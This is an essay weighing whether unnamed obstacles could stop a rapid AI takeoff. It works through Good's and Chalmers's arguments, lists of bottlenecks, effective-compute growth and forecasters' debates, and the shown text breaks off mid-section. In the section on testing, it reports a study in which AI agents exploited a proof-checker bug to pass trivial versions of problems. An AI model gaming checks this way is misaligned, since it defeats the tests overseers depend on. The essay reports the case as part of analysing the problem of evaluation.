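# Unseen obstacles to rapid AI progress, and how to judge claims that a barrier exists

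## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same faster. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design even better machines. Good wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

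Much of the later argument is about the word "unquestionably". Quoting Good's passage half a century later, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that many people had since gone on "to question Good's unquestionable". They had reason to, because the argument is close to true by definition only up to the point where the machine can design better machines. An explosion also requires the improvements to keep coming, at a good size and without long waits. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale of ability, the successor designs one that is 5 points better, the next gain is 2.5 points, and so on. Every machine in the series designs a better one, as Good said, but the series never gets more than 20 points past its start. Or suppose each gain stays at 10 points but needs a new generation of factories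 and so takes twenty years, which is too slow to call an explosion.

To justify using the word, one would have to know that nothing makes the gains shrink or slow down. A good enough theory could show this. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by piling up layers of uranium bricks. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate beforehand that the reaction would become self-sustaining between layers 56 and 57. Nobody understands the difficulty of improving an AI system that well. The other way is to look for things that would stop the process, find none, and have good reason to think the search would have found any that existed. Most of the dispute is about whether anyone has such a reason.

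Good was less sure than the word "unquestionably" suggests. He had already used it in an earlier and more hedged essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). There he wrote that once people had taught a machine its own construction and asked it to design a larger one, there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science", by which he meant far faster progress than any science had ever made. But he also allowed that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling". Machines below it would be extremely useful for retrieving information, and would translate languages and write mostly uninspired music. He thought it only "odds on", or more likely than not, that no ceiling existed. In his notes, he suggested that a brain with too many neurons might run into insuperable problems of organisation, as businesses and countries can when they grow too large, though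 he preferred other explanations for the limits of human brains. A correspondent, R. A. Fairthorne, had also warned him that experiments on small artificial networks might be very misleading about large ones.

So Good meant his certainty to apply to what happens after machines get past the ceiling. Even there, his own notes don't seem to justify it, since a problem of organisation that doesn't affect the first machine could well affect the larger one it designs.

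### Prior, likelihood ratio, updating

Weighing evidence of this kind takes some probability theory. A prior probability is how likely a claim seems before one sees the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Updating means multiplying the prior odds by this ratio. Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 20% chance that the roof leaks, or odds of 1 to 4, and then finds a damp patch in the attic. If a leaking roof produces such a patch 90% of the time, and a sound roof has one 10% of the time, as it might from condensation, the ratio is 9. The odds become 9 to 4, which is a probability of about 69%.

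No likelihood ratio can change a prior of exactly 0 or 1. Good, an early champion of Bayesian statistics, knew this. According to Gizmodo, he gave even the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from any new data. Good's "unquestionably" literally means a probability of 1, but a charitable reader will take it as something like 99% and can then ask what evidence would justify that much confidence.

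### Obstacles, bottlenecks and barriers

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is rapid if it takes months or a few years. "Far beyond" is vague, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a threshold at which a system reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. The paper defines human level as the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion is one way AI could cross this wide gap. Larger computers, new kinds of algorithm or big collectives of cooperating AI systems might also take AI across it, or help.

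An obstacle is anything that slows the growth of AI capability, whether by a little or a lot. Obstacles act in different ways, which can be illustrated with examples from cooking. Water in an open pot cannot get much hotter than about 100°C however high the flame, which is a hard limit. Squeezing a lemon has diminishing returns, because the first squeeze gets most of the juice and each one after gets less. A bakery whose only oven is full all day cannot double its output by hiring bakers, because the oven is the scarce input. Dough causes a delay because it needs an hour to rise however many people are working.

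Genewein and colleagues discuss possible barriers of every kind to AI progress. Physics and the theory of computation set limits that even a superintelligence could not exceed, though these may be far above anything people build. Research tends to get harder as a field matures; they cite an estimate that maintaining the historical rate of progress in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Good training data, energy and chips may run short. Physical experiments and chip manufacturing take time that faster thinking cannot shorten at will. For each bottleneck, they also name things that might counter it, and they treat its eventual size as an open research question.

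Delays can slow growth more than people expect, as Fermi's reactor shows. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, by the decay of short-lived fission products. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons alone had multiplied at 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The delay made the doubling time about 1,200 times longer, but the reaction kept growing. Yudkowsky uses the reactor as a simple starting example rather than as evidence about AI, which seems right.

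A bottleneck is a step or input that limits the whole process no matter how much the other steps speed up. For example, suppose a research cycle takes ten days, with eight spent thinking and coding and two spent waiting for an experiment to finish. Even if the thinking and coding became instantaneous, the cycle would still take two days, so research would go at most five times as fast.

A barrier is an obstacle large enough to prevent a rapid takeoff over the period in question. Whether the two-day wait is a barrier depends on how much research separates human-level AI from something far beyond it. If human researchers would have needed ten years to do that research, doing it five times as fast takes two years, and the takeoff is still rapid. If they would have needed a century, it takes twenty years, and the wait is a barrier.

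Genewein and colleagues draw a similar distinction between frictions, which slow progress, and blockers, which halt it for years. The two distinctions differ slightly, because an obstacle that stretches a takeoff from two years to twenty is a barrier even if progress never stops. But they serve much the same purpose, which is to guard against two easy mistakes. People can show that an obstacle exists and then argue as though it were a barrier, or show that it isn't a barrier and then forecast as though it had no effect.

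### Three questions that people run together

Whether AI will reach human level, how fast it will go beyond that, and how fast the world will change as a result are separate questions. People often treat them as one, and so mistake an obstacle to one for an obstacle to all. When the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument, he used one premise for reaching human level and separate premises for going beyond it (Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*).

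Good's forecasts show why the separation matters. In 1962 he guessed that all this would happen in 1978. In 1965, in a passage quoted in Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity*, he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. His being wrong about the arrival is a reason to distrust his sense of how hard it is to build such a machine, but it is only weak evidence of how fast things would move once somebody had.

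Obstacles can be sorted in the same way. If models could not keep learning after their training ends, that might keep AI below human level, but it would leave open what happens once somebody fixes the problem. Systems trained on human concepts may also be unable to form new ones from raw data, which Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. Such systems could match people in every area and then stall near that level, at least individually. Even a superintelligent system that designed a cure in an afternoon would have to wait for patients in a clinical trial to get better, which would slow medicine but not necessarily the development of the next AI system.

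The world can also change fast while the takeoff is slow or never comes. Genewein and colleagues consider a case in which the best systems stop improving but computing and algorithms keep getting cheaper. If the cost of running a fixed piece of AI work falls fourfold each year, which they consider conservative, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. Yudkowsky makes a related point about an older economic model by Robin Hanson, in which computers run copies of human minds. In that model, the world economy doubles in months even though no mind is smarter than a human one. So a barrier to rapid takeoff, if one exists, would not by itself mean that the next few decades will bring little change.

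### Where AI stands in December 2026

Several things that were in doubt a year or two ago are now settled. The research organisation METR rates software tasks by how long they would take a human expert, and records the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. For the leading systems, that length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It was about five hours in January 2026, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a post by a METR researcher whose forecasts looked much too conservative within about a month. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In mathematics, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced on 20 November that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in the subject.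 *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians had verified it with several checking programs by the next day. AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. In May, Anthropic put Claude's share of the company's merged code at 80%, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026).

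### The positions

People who accept all of this still disagree about the takeoff. Their disagreement depends partly on the difference between a named obstacle, which someone has described in enough detail for others to examine, and an unnamed obstacle, which people expect to exist although nobody can say what it is.

Some argue that researchers have found an answer to each known obstacle, so we should expect a rapid takeoff unless someone raises a new objection. Others reply that large projects usually discover their worst obstacles by running into them, so we should expect unnamed obstacles here too, however good the answers to the named ones are. Still others think a particular obstacle is already visible. Salvaggio, for example, argues that recent gains come from training on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, while AI agents remain poor at choosing which hypotheses to test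 and at recognising when an approach has failed.

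## The case that the known obstacles have been answered

People have proposed possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion for about as long as they have discussed one. If others have examined these proposals and found no obstacle large enough to be a barrier, that looks like a good reason to expect a rapid takeoff. Chalmers gave this argument its most careful form in 2010 by breaking Good's reasoning into separate premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was wrong.

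### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues in three steps:

1. Humans will build AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

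"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps, but he chose longer periods to be safe. His conclusion is therefore weaker than the claim that takeoff will be rapid. If AI++ arrived forty years after AI, he would have been right, even though something had prevented a rapid takeoff.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a ban on the research could be one. Chalmers avoided defining a defeater as anything that would prevent the explosion, because he would then have shown only that the explosion will happen unless something prevents it. Diminishing returns don't count as a defeater, because they would mean that the systems lack the capacity in the first place, so he has to argue against them.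 He admits that a shortage of resources could count as either a defeater or a lack of capacity. That matters more now than in 2010, because someone who expects chips or energy to run short can accept all three premises and still expect no explosion.

The second premise depends on people building AI by a method they can easily improve. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't improve the process to produce geniuses. Machine learning is more promising, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

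The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, the series passes 100 times its starting level after 49 generations. If the gain halves with each generation instead, the series soon levels off. The thesis doesn't specify how long a generation takes, and at a year each, 49 generations would take about half a century. To get rapid progress, Chalmers also assumes that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

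Yudkowsky also thinks the key issue is how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that Chalmers hasn't given enough support for his assumptions about growth.

### The obstacles he considered

Chalmers sorts obstacles by which part of the process they would disrupt. Structural obstacles would prevent intelligence from amplifying itself. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had just happened to reach one such obstacle, an upper limit on intelligence that humans may already be near. Another possible obstacle is that humans can't build anything more intelligent than themselves, though progress in programming and the prospect of simulating a brain suggest otherwise.

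He considers diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle. His main answer is that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. He treats the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person as fairly small, but the difference in what they designed as "the difference between a computer and nothing of importance". He adds that when small improvements stop working, designers can switch to a promising design that is very different from the current one. Even if gains in intelligence did shrink, a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects.

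These answers have some force, but they leave a lot unresolved. The Turing example compares two people at one moment, before anyone had made the discovery, so it is little evidence of how returns change as designers use up the easier discoveries. The point about evolution concerns only the limits of intelligence itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes these limits from lower ceilings, such as the most that the available resources can support or the most that any neural network can do. The process could even stall below those ceilings because of some limitation in the AI that started it.

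If there is a correlation obstacle, AI could get better at designing AI without getting better at much else that people care about. Chalmers replies that an AI that is good enough at design could probably build other systems with the missing abilities, though he considers it an open question how strongly design ability is connected to other abilities.

That leaves the defeaters, which he divides into situational and motivational. Situational defeaters include disasters and shortages. He notes that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, but he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. Motivational defeaters arise when people don't want to build more intelligent systems, when they stop others from building them, or when AI+ declines to create its successors. He thinks these are the most likely to prevent an explosion, though he finds it "far from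 obvious" that there will be any. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise warns that politics could stop a technically possible acceleration.

In 2012 Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his article. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had objected that ever-smaller gains approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument defines each new generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. That meets the formal objection but leaves open whether anyone can build such generations, as Chalmers acknowledges. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord had argued that ordinary computers can never create machines of a more powerful mathematical class. Chalmers replied that AI++, his term for superintelligent machines, needn't belong to a more powerful class, because intelligence can vary widely within the ordinary one, as it does between a mouse and Einstein. Another philosopher,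 Jesse Prinz, suggested that humanity might well destroy itself first. Chalmers replied that his conclusion holds only if no such "defeater" prevents it.

Chalmers's argument has been tested less thoroughly than its survival of 26 commentaries suggests. He was mildly disappointed that none of them focused on the proportionality thesis, on which he thought the argument's success might largely depend.

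He also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a "superteacher" could teach even better teachers, so there would unquestionably be a teaching explosion. One likely flaw is that a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. AI designers may escape this problem, since they can redesign the thing they are improving and teachers can't redesign brains. But that claim about AI design needs its own evidence, which Good's wording doesn't provide.

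### Sandberg's list and the replies to it

In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford held a workshop on intelligence explosions. Anders Sandberg, a futurist who took part, noticed how confident some people were about the speed of self-improvement, although they disagreed about what it would be. He asked an email list which factors would limit it most and suggested seven:

- the rate of economic growth
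- the availability of investment
- the gathering of empirical information, for example by experiment
- the complexity of software
- the demand for hardware compared with the supply
- bandwidth, or how much data can move between or within systems
- delays due to the speed of light

"Clearly many more can be suggested", he added.

The fullest reply came from two AI researchers, Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore 2011). They thank Sandberg for making it easy to provide "a clear refutation" of the case against an explosion. They assume an AI good enough to work in an AI research laboratory, and ask whether anything would stop it from reaching 100 or 1,000 times the human level. Like Chalmers, they don't insist on speed. They would count even a climb that took a century as an explosion of sorts.

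Events have most clearly confirmed their reply about money. In 2011 investment in human-level AI was, in their words, "noticeably weak". They predicted that companies and governments would invest heavily once such systems existed or seemed close, whatever the state of the economy. Heavy investment began before any AI could do all of a researcher's job. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect capital investments of more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times the 2024 level, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

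But this doesn't show that spending can keep growing this fast. In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) puts five technology companies' infrastructure spending for the year at up to $828 billion, and reports that fears about this spending contributed to a $1 trillion fall in the Nasdaq 100's value.

The reply about hardware has also held up fairly well. Loosemore and Goertzel argued that if the first human-level AI needed a supercomputer, people could quickly make perhaps hundreds of copies but not a million, which would slow the start of an intelligence explosion until hardware got cheaper. If it needed less, one expert system could become a community of experts almost at once. Companies now run many copies of each trained model, although training a leading one still takes an enormous amount of hardware.

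Their reply about experiments remains in dispute. They accept that some experiments may be slow however clever the experimenter is, just as nine women can't produce a baby in one month. But they argue that some slow experiments may be avoidable. Instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow, an AI might find a small, quick experiment that gives the same information. They also observe that companies complain about the cost and scarcity of researchers, not about the slowness of nature. It would be a strange coincidence, they say, if science had reached the limits of its talent and of its experimental speed at the same time. They conclude that the limits on experiments must lie further ahead, "out of sight".

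But I. J. Good's machine would remove the shortage of talent, and the complaints might then change. Experiments may not be a bottleneck today, but AI could reach 1,000 times the human level only if they didn't become one, or got much faster, as thinking sped up a thousandfold. As Loosemore and Goertzel say, more researchers would surely find some faster methods, but they give no reason to think the methods would be that much faster.

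AI researchers now complain about computing power as well as staff, because they need it for experiments as well as for running models. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that it came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews, although some interviewees saw it as an engineering problem that scaling could solve. One participant still called human time a massive constraint, which fits the older complaint about staff. A reviewer of *Singularity Hypotheses*, the 2012 book that reprinted the article, found this chapter the most interesting but expected slow experiments to be an important limit.

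The question is still open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls computing power for experiments one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, but leaves it out of its model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds the evidence on computing power mixed.

The remaining replies all rely on speed. If an AI's software proves too complex to improve, the AI can develop faster hardware instead. If limits on its internal bandwidth keep it from thinking more deeply, it can still think faster, because signals in the brain are slow and electronic ones can be much faster. Loosemore and Goertzel use the same comparison to argue that the speed of light won't matter until an AI is perhaps a thousand times faster than a brain.

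This fallback is weaker than it looks, because today's AI already runs on electronic chips and so has used some of the advantage that electronics has over neurons. Further speed has to come from better chips or better use of them. Loosemore and Goertzel themselves say that to get faster hardware, an AI would have to set up a laboratory and do experiments, some of them possibly slow. Their answer to the software problem therefore depends partly on their disputed answer to the problem of experiments.

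They also admit that, because so many factors interact, "even the tiniest, least-anticipated factor" could set the pace or start the explosion, and they warn against overly firm conclusions. Yet they end by saying that the step from human-level AI to an explosion "should not presently be a subject of serious doubt". These claims are hard to reconcile, because if an unanticipated factor could set the pace, good answers about the anticipated ones can't remove serious doubt.

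The futurist Peter Bishop raised a related worry in a response printed with Loosemore and Goertzel's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2012), the book version of the article. He looked for assumptions that had plausible alternatives, and one was that the AI would understand its own design. Humans might build it as a neural network without understanding how it reached its judgments, and it might understand itself no better. Current AI systems are neural networks that their builders only partly understand. But researchers have kept improving them, so a lack of self-understanding may be less of an obstacle than either side supposed.

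### The same argument in 2026

Genewein and colleagues work through possible obstacles in much the same way. They see several routes to superintelligence besides self-improvement, which strengthens the case because an obstacle on one route needn't block the others. For example, if individual systems stalled near human level, millions of them working together might still far surpass it.

They then pair seven obstacles with things that might counter them:

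| Obstacle | Possible counters |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs short | Data from simulations, self-play and AI output; algorithms that learn from less |
| Money, chips, energy or materials can't keep up | Income from AI; greater efficiency; more construction |
| Neural networks trained in today's way aren't enough | Research on additions or replacements, with help from existing AI |
| Research gets harder | AI researchers with better hypotheses, who need fewer experiments |
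| AI can't form new concepts from raw data | Large groups of AIs; training through interaction with the world |
| Tests can't measure general ability beyond the human level quickly enough | AI that writes tests and helps human judges |
| Society deliberately slows AI down | Economic pressure and competition between countries |

Several of these obstacles were familiar by 2011. Chalmers had discussed deliberate slowdown, and Sandberg had listed investment and hardware, but neither had listed the problem of testing. An AI that improves itself needs a way to tell whether a change helped, and fast optimisation can exploit any flaw in the test. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread to other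 agents, although some tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Better tests, the proposed answer, could have caught this trick, but Genewein and colleagues say that nobody has solved the general problem of building tests that work beyond the human level.

Genewein and colleagues reach a much weaker conclusion than Loosemore and Goertzel did. They call their list "non-exhaustive" and say that self-improvement might fizzle out fairly quickly, and also that nobody can rule out continued acceleration. Loosemore and Goertzel treated a plausible answer to an obstacle as a reason to stop worrying about it. Genewein and colleagues treat it as something that might work, depending on how strong it is relative to the obstacle as AI grows. For instance, a simulation may provide useful training data but not enough of it. I think this is the better reading of the evidence.

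### The growth of effective compute

There is also a support for the argument that doesn't depend on anyone's list. The resources behind AI have grown steadily for a decade, and that growth already includes the effect of whatever obstacles AI met on the way. Genewein and colleagues combine three trends into a measure called effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it:

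- A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year.
- Investment in computing hardware grows about 2.5 times each year.
- Algorithms improve, so that the same computing power does about 3 times as much work each year.

Suppose that each year a company spends 2.5 times as much on computing power, each dollar buys 1.5 times as much of it, and better algorithms triple what each unit can do. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 2.5 × 1.5 × 3 = 11.25 a year, which the paper rounds down to 10. At that rate, it grows a thousandfold in three years and ten-billion-fold in ten.

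The long-range figures are very sensitive to the factors. The nearly threefold rise in spending that Chang reports works out to growth of about 1.7 times a year. It covers all capital spending by four companies, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2.5, but using it instead would put total growth below 8 times a year. If investment stopped growing, total growth would be 4.5 times a year, and the increase over ten years would be about 3.4 million times instead of ten billion.

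The factors may also depend on some of the listed obstacles. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes an argument by Beren Millidge that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". If Millidge is right, a shortage of good data could slow the growth of the third factor too.

More importantly, effective compute measures what goes into AI, not how much capability comes out. The factor of 3 comes from measuring how much less compute is needed to reach a level of performance that earlier systems had already reached, so it doesn't show how much the next level will need. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the step before, tenfold annual growth produces one step a year, which is steady progress with no explosion. If ability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think either could happen,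 or anything in between.

The calculation does imply that people could run far more copies of a given system. After ten-billion-fold growth, each copy that can run today could become more copies than there are people alive. This is also how they answer the worry that research gets harder. Sustaining chip progress has required an 18-fold increase in researchers since the 1970s. The number of digital researchers could rise that much in about fifteen months with tenfold yearly growth, or in about two years with 4.5-fold yearly growth if spending stayed the same. Both are far quicker than training people. But Genewein and colleagues point out that even very fast digital researchers would have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results. The speedup from running more copies therefore depends on the experiments as well.

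### What the argument needs

The argument that a rapid takeoff is likely requires nearly all the answers to the known obstacles to be right. If there are seven obstacles, and each answer independently has a 90% chance of keeping its obstacle from being a barrier, the chance that all seven succeed is 0.9^7, or about 48%. With 99% for each answer, it is about 93%. The chances probably aren't independent, since several answers rely on the same advances in hardware. This helps the argument somewhat, because it makes the answers more likely to succeed together. If all seven always succeeded or failed together, and each had a 90% chance, the chance that all succeed would also be 90%.

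The answers also have to hold when the obstacles are combined. One obstacle that stretches a two-year takeoff to four years isn't a barrier, but three obstacles that each double the time would stretch it to sixteen. Someone could therefore be right to dismiss each obstacle separately and still be wrong about the takeoff.

The list also has to be nearly complete. If there is a 30% chance that it leaves out a barrier, the chance of a rapid takeoff is at most 70%, even with perfect answers to everything on the list.

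## The case for expecting obstacles that nobody can name

Some forecasters think any list of obstacles quite likely leaves out something important, although they can't say what. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, made this case in Habryka's *AI Timelines* (2023), a written dialogue with Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI. Habryka, the moderator, asked how long it would be until AI could do 99% of current fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

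That question is strictly about when AI reaches roughly human level, not about takeoff. But the dialogue covered both, partly because all three took seriously a model by Tom Davidson, which does too. The model estimates how much computing power it would take to train AI that can do people's work, when companies will have that much, and how much AI will speed up its own development along the way.

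### A 50% chance of missing something

Erdil said he would agree with Cotra if the model was basically right. But he gave it a 50% chance of having captured all or most of what mattered, which he considered high for such an uncertain subject. He found it plausible that "we're missing something important", even though any particular thing they could name was unlikely to be the missing piece.

A forecaster can doubt each specific obstacle and still, without contradiction, expect that one exists. Suppose there are fifty things a model might have missed, and each has a 1% chance of being the one important omission. Anyone who bets on a particular candidate will almost certainly lose, but there is a 50% chance that the model has missed something important.

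Doubt of this kind can lengthen a forecast even if the forecaster names no obstacle. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of doing nearly all remote work within 13 years if the model is right, and a 10% chance if it isn't. Someone who thinks the model is as likely to be right as wrong should put the chance at 30%. Erdil's timeline was long because he saw no other clear path to human-level AI if scaling up computing power wasn't enough.

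Erdil gave an example from his own thinking. One can set an upper limit on the computing power that human-level AI needs by estimating how much computation evolution used to produce the human brain. Erdil had thought this limit quite solid. Later he noticed that only intelligent beings can make the estimate, so they will always find that evolution succeeded, even if it usually takes far more computation than it took on Earth. The correction turned out to be inconsequential, but he couldn't have known that before working through it. He saw no reason to trust his own reasoning as much as the other two seemed to trust theirs. The example is mixed evidence, because it shows that a careful person can overlook something basic, but also that the omission may not matter.

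Erdil was also wary of any argument with a wild conclusion, such as that humanity will use 1,000 times as much energy within 10 or 20 years. He could imagine compelling stories for and against this, and found it hard to judge between them. He compared his caution to that of bettors who stake less than their own model implies they should. Under the Kelly rule, a standard betting formula, the share of one's money to stake at even odds is twice the probability of winning, minus one. Someone who thinks they have a 70% chance would stake 40%. If they stake half of that, they are betting as though their chance were 60%, halfway between their own estimate and the 50% implied by the odds.

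The comparison fits AI less well, because there is no clear market estimate to move towards. Erdil himself thought it hard to say what prices would look like if investors expected human-level AI soon. Kokotajlo replied that building models and debating them is a better way to judge whether a conclusion is true than considering how wild it sounds.

### Details and small pieces

Cotra doubted the model less, but she had a more concrete reason to expect trouble. AI products in 2023 were only about as good as she had pictured them being in 2021. She attributed this to a general pattern in which "actually making stuff work is a huge pain". She suspected that even getting from one GPT version to the next had taken hard work on many problems, such as handling longer documents and keeping thousands of chips busy at once. So she didn't expect research to go ten times faster as soon as an AI system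 seemed able to do a machine learning engineer's job. People would first have to fit the system into their work and then change how they worked to make better use of it.

Kokotajlo accepted that he had underestimated this, but thought it would add a few years at most and that AI could do much of the tedious work itself. Cotra didn't think the details would stop AI from transforming the world either. She expected many obstacles, most of them small, which could add up to a barrier only if AI couldn't clear them much faster than people do.

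The economist Robin Hanson has a theory of why there should be so many obstacles. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that most innovation consists of "lots of little things", with a few bigger ones. The most-cited papers in any academic field receive a fairly small share of its citations. The best locomotives have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, and the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. Big ideas also tend to need many small ones before they work.

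Hanson thought this affected how soon human-level AI might arrive. If it needs a single breakthrough, which could come at any time and takes 200 years on average, the chance of getting it is about 0.5% in any given year, including the next. But if it needs thousands of small advances and researchers are only halfway through them, they will almost certainly not finish next year.

Hanson applied the same idea to intelligence explosions in *The Age of Em*. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a passage in which he compares brains to cities and ecosystems, where the overall design matters less than "a mass of capable detail". If he is right, the unnamed obstacles may be thousands of missing details that nobody could list in advance, because each is too minor to notice until someone needs it.

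In that passage, Hanson was arguing against a "local" explosion, in which one small team finds a powerful new design and overtakes the rest of the world within days or months, rather than against rapid takeoff in general. A reader complained that the works he cited were weaker than his claims, and Muehlhauser agreed.

The bigger problem for Hanson's argument is that small advances can come quickly. The length of the software tasks that AI can finish, for example, has grown smoothly and very fast. A million AI systems working at once would get through thousands of small problems much faster than a few people working through them one by one. In 2019, Hanson said that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. That now looks far too long, although AI has mostly improved in the gradual way he described.

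### Features that look obvious afterwards

The important factors that people overlook aren't always technical. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives examples of things its author failed to foresee but later thought were foreseeable. In the Covid pandemic, for instance, the author expected a larger difference between countries with and without lockdowns, having overlooked that people who read about crowded hospitals would stay home without being told to.

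The AI examples are similar. The author hadn't expected a product like ChatGPT to alarm people who had never thought about AI before. Much early discussion of AI risk was about whether a dangerous system could escape from a sealed computer, but companies connected their systems to the internet themselves because that made the systems more useful.

In each case the forecast followed one trend, such as infections or AI capability, and held everything else fixed. This produced what the post calls an "incongruent" future, such as one where hospitals overflow while people go to restaurants as normal. A forecast of rapid takeoff could contain the same mistake if it has AI going far beyond human ability in a year while governments, voters and companies carry on much as they do today. Their reactions might slow AI down or speed it up, but it would be strange if they had no effect.

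People foresaw some of these developments better than the post suggests. One commenter pointed out that published work had already discussed the financial incentive to release such systems. Another, who had bought the book in question, complained that the passage was hidden in chapter 22. So even when nobody in a debate can name an obstacle, someone may have described it elsewhere, and forecasters can find some of these obstacles by reading more widely.

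### Who looks for the counterarguments

Nuño Sempere, another forecaster, gives a reason to distrust even a wide reading of the literature. He was writing about confident predictions that AI will cause a catastrophe, but his argument applies equally to the claim that the known obstacles have been answered. A small group of intelligent people has spent years working out the case that AI will soon be enormously powerful, while no group has put the same effort into the case against, because people who find the idea silly mostly work on other things. The arguments in favour therefore look stronger than they are, even to someone who weighs both sides fairly.

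He drew partly on an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, which Noosphere89 (2025) quotes in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*. Trammell describes how people drop out of a long argument. Suppose 1,000 people start on an argument with five steps, and at each step 30% of those who are left find it unconvincing and give up. About 168 people get to the end, and they all believe the conclusion. They know that most people who considered any given objection rejected it, since 70% got past each step. They will feel very secure, but they would feel this way whether the conclusion was true or false.

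This gives people a reason to discount the agreement of experts who have studied the case most closely, but it is little evidence of whether the case is sound. One of Sempere's fellow forecasters noted that evolutionary biologists have also put more work into answering creationists than most outsiders would, and the biologists are right. A commenter on Noosphere89's post had spent about four years reading critics' replies, including Hanson's, and became more worried about AI because the replies seemed to miss the main points. Noosphere89 accepted that bad objections are some evidence for a claim but thought selection makes this evidence weak.

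The imbalance is probably smaller now than when Sempere wrote. Economists and AI researchers have since built detailed models of what might limit automated research, and Erdil spent years working on such questions at Epoch AI.

### Multiplying the steps

There is also a way to turn doubt about many separate things into a number. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, consider artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They name ten things that must go right by 2043 and estimate the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones have gone right:

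| What has to happen | Chance |
|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for such AI | 60% |
| They find a way for it to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| It costs less than $25 an hour to do a person's work | 16% |
| People invent good, cheap robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| The production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays that AI itself causes don't derail it | 90% |
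| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

Multiplying these together gives 0.4%. Only two of the ten are below 46%, so the product is low mainly because there are so many factors. The factors would have to average about 79% for the product to reach 10%, and about 93% for it to reach 50%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities will nearly always give a low answer, and that one should therefore ask whether the method is fair.

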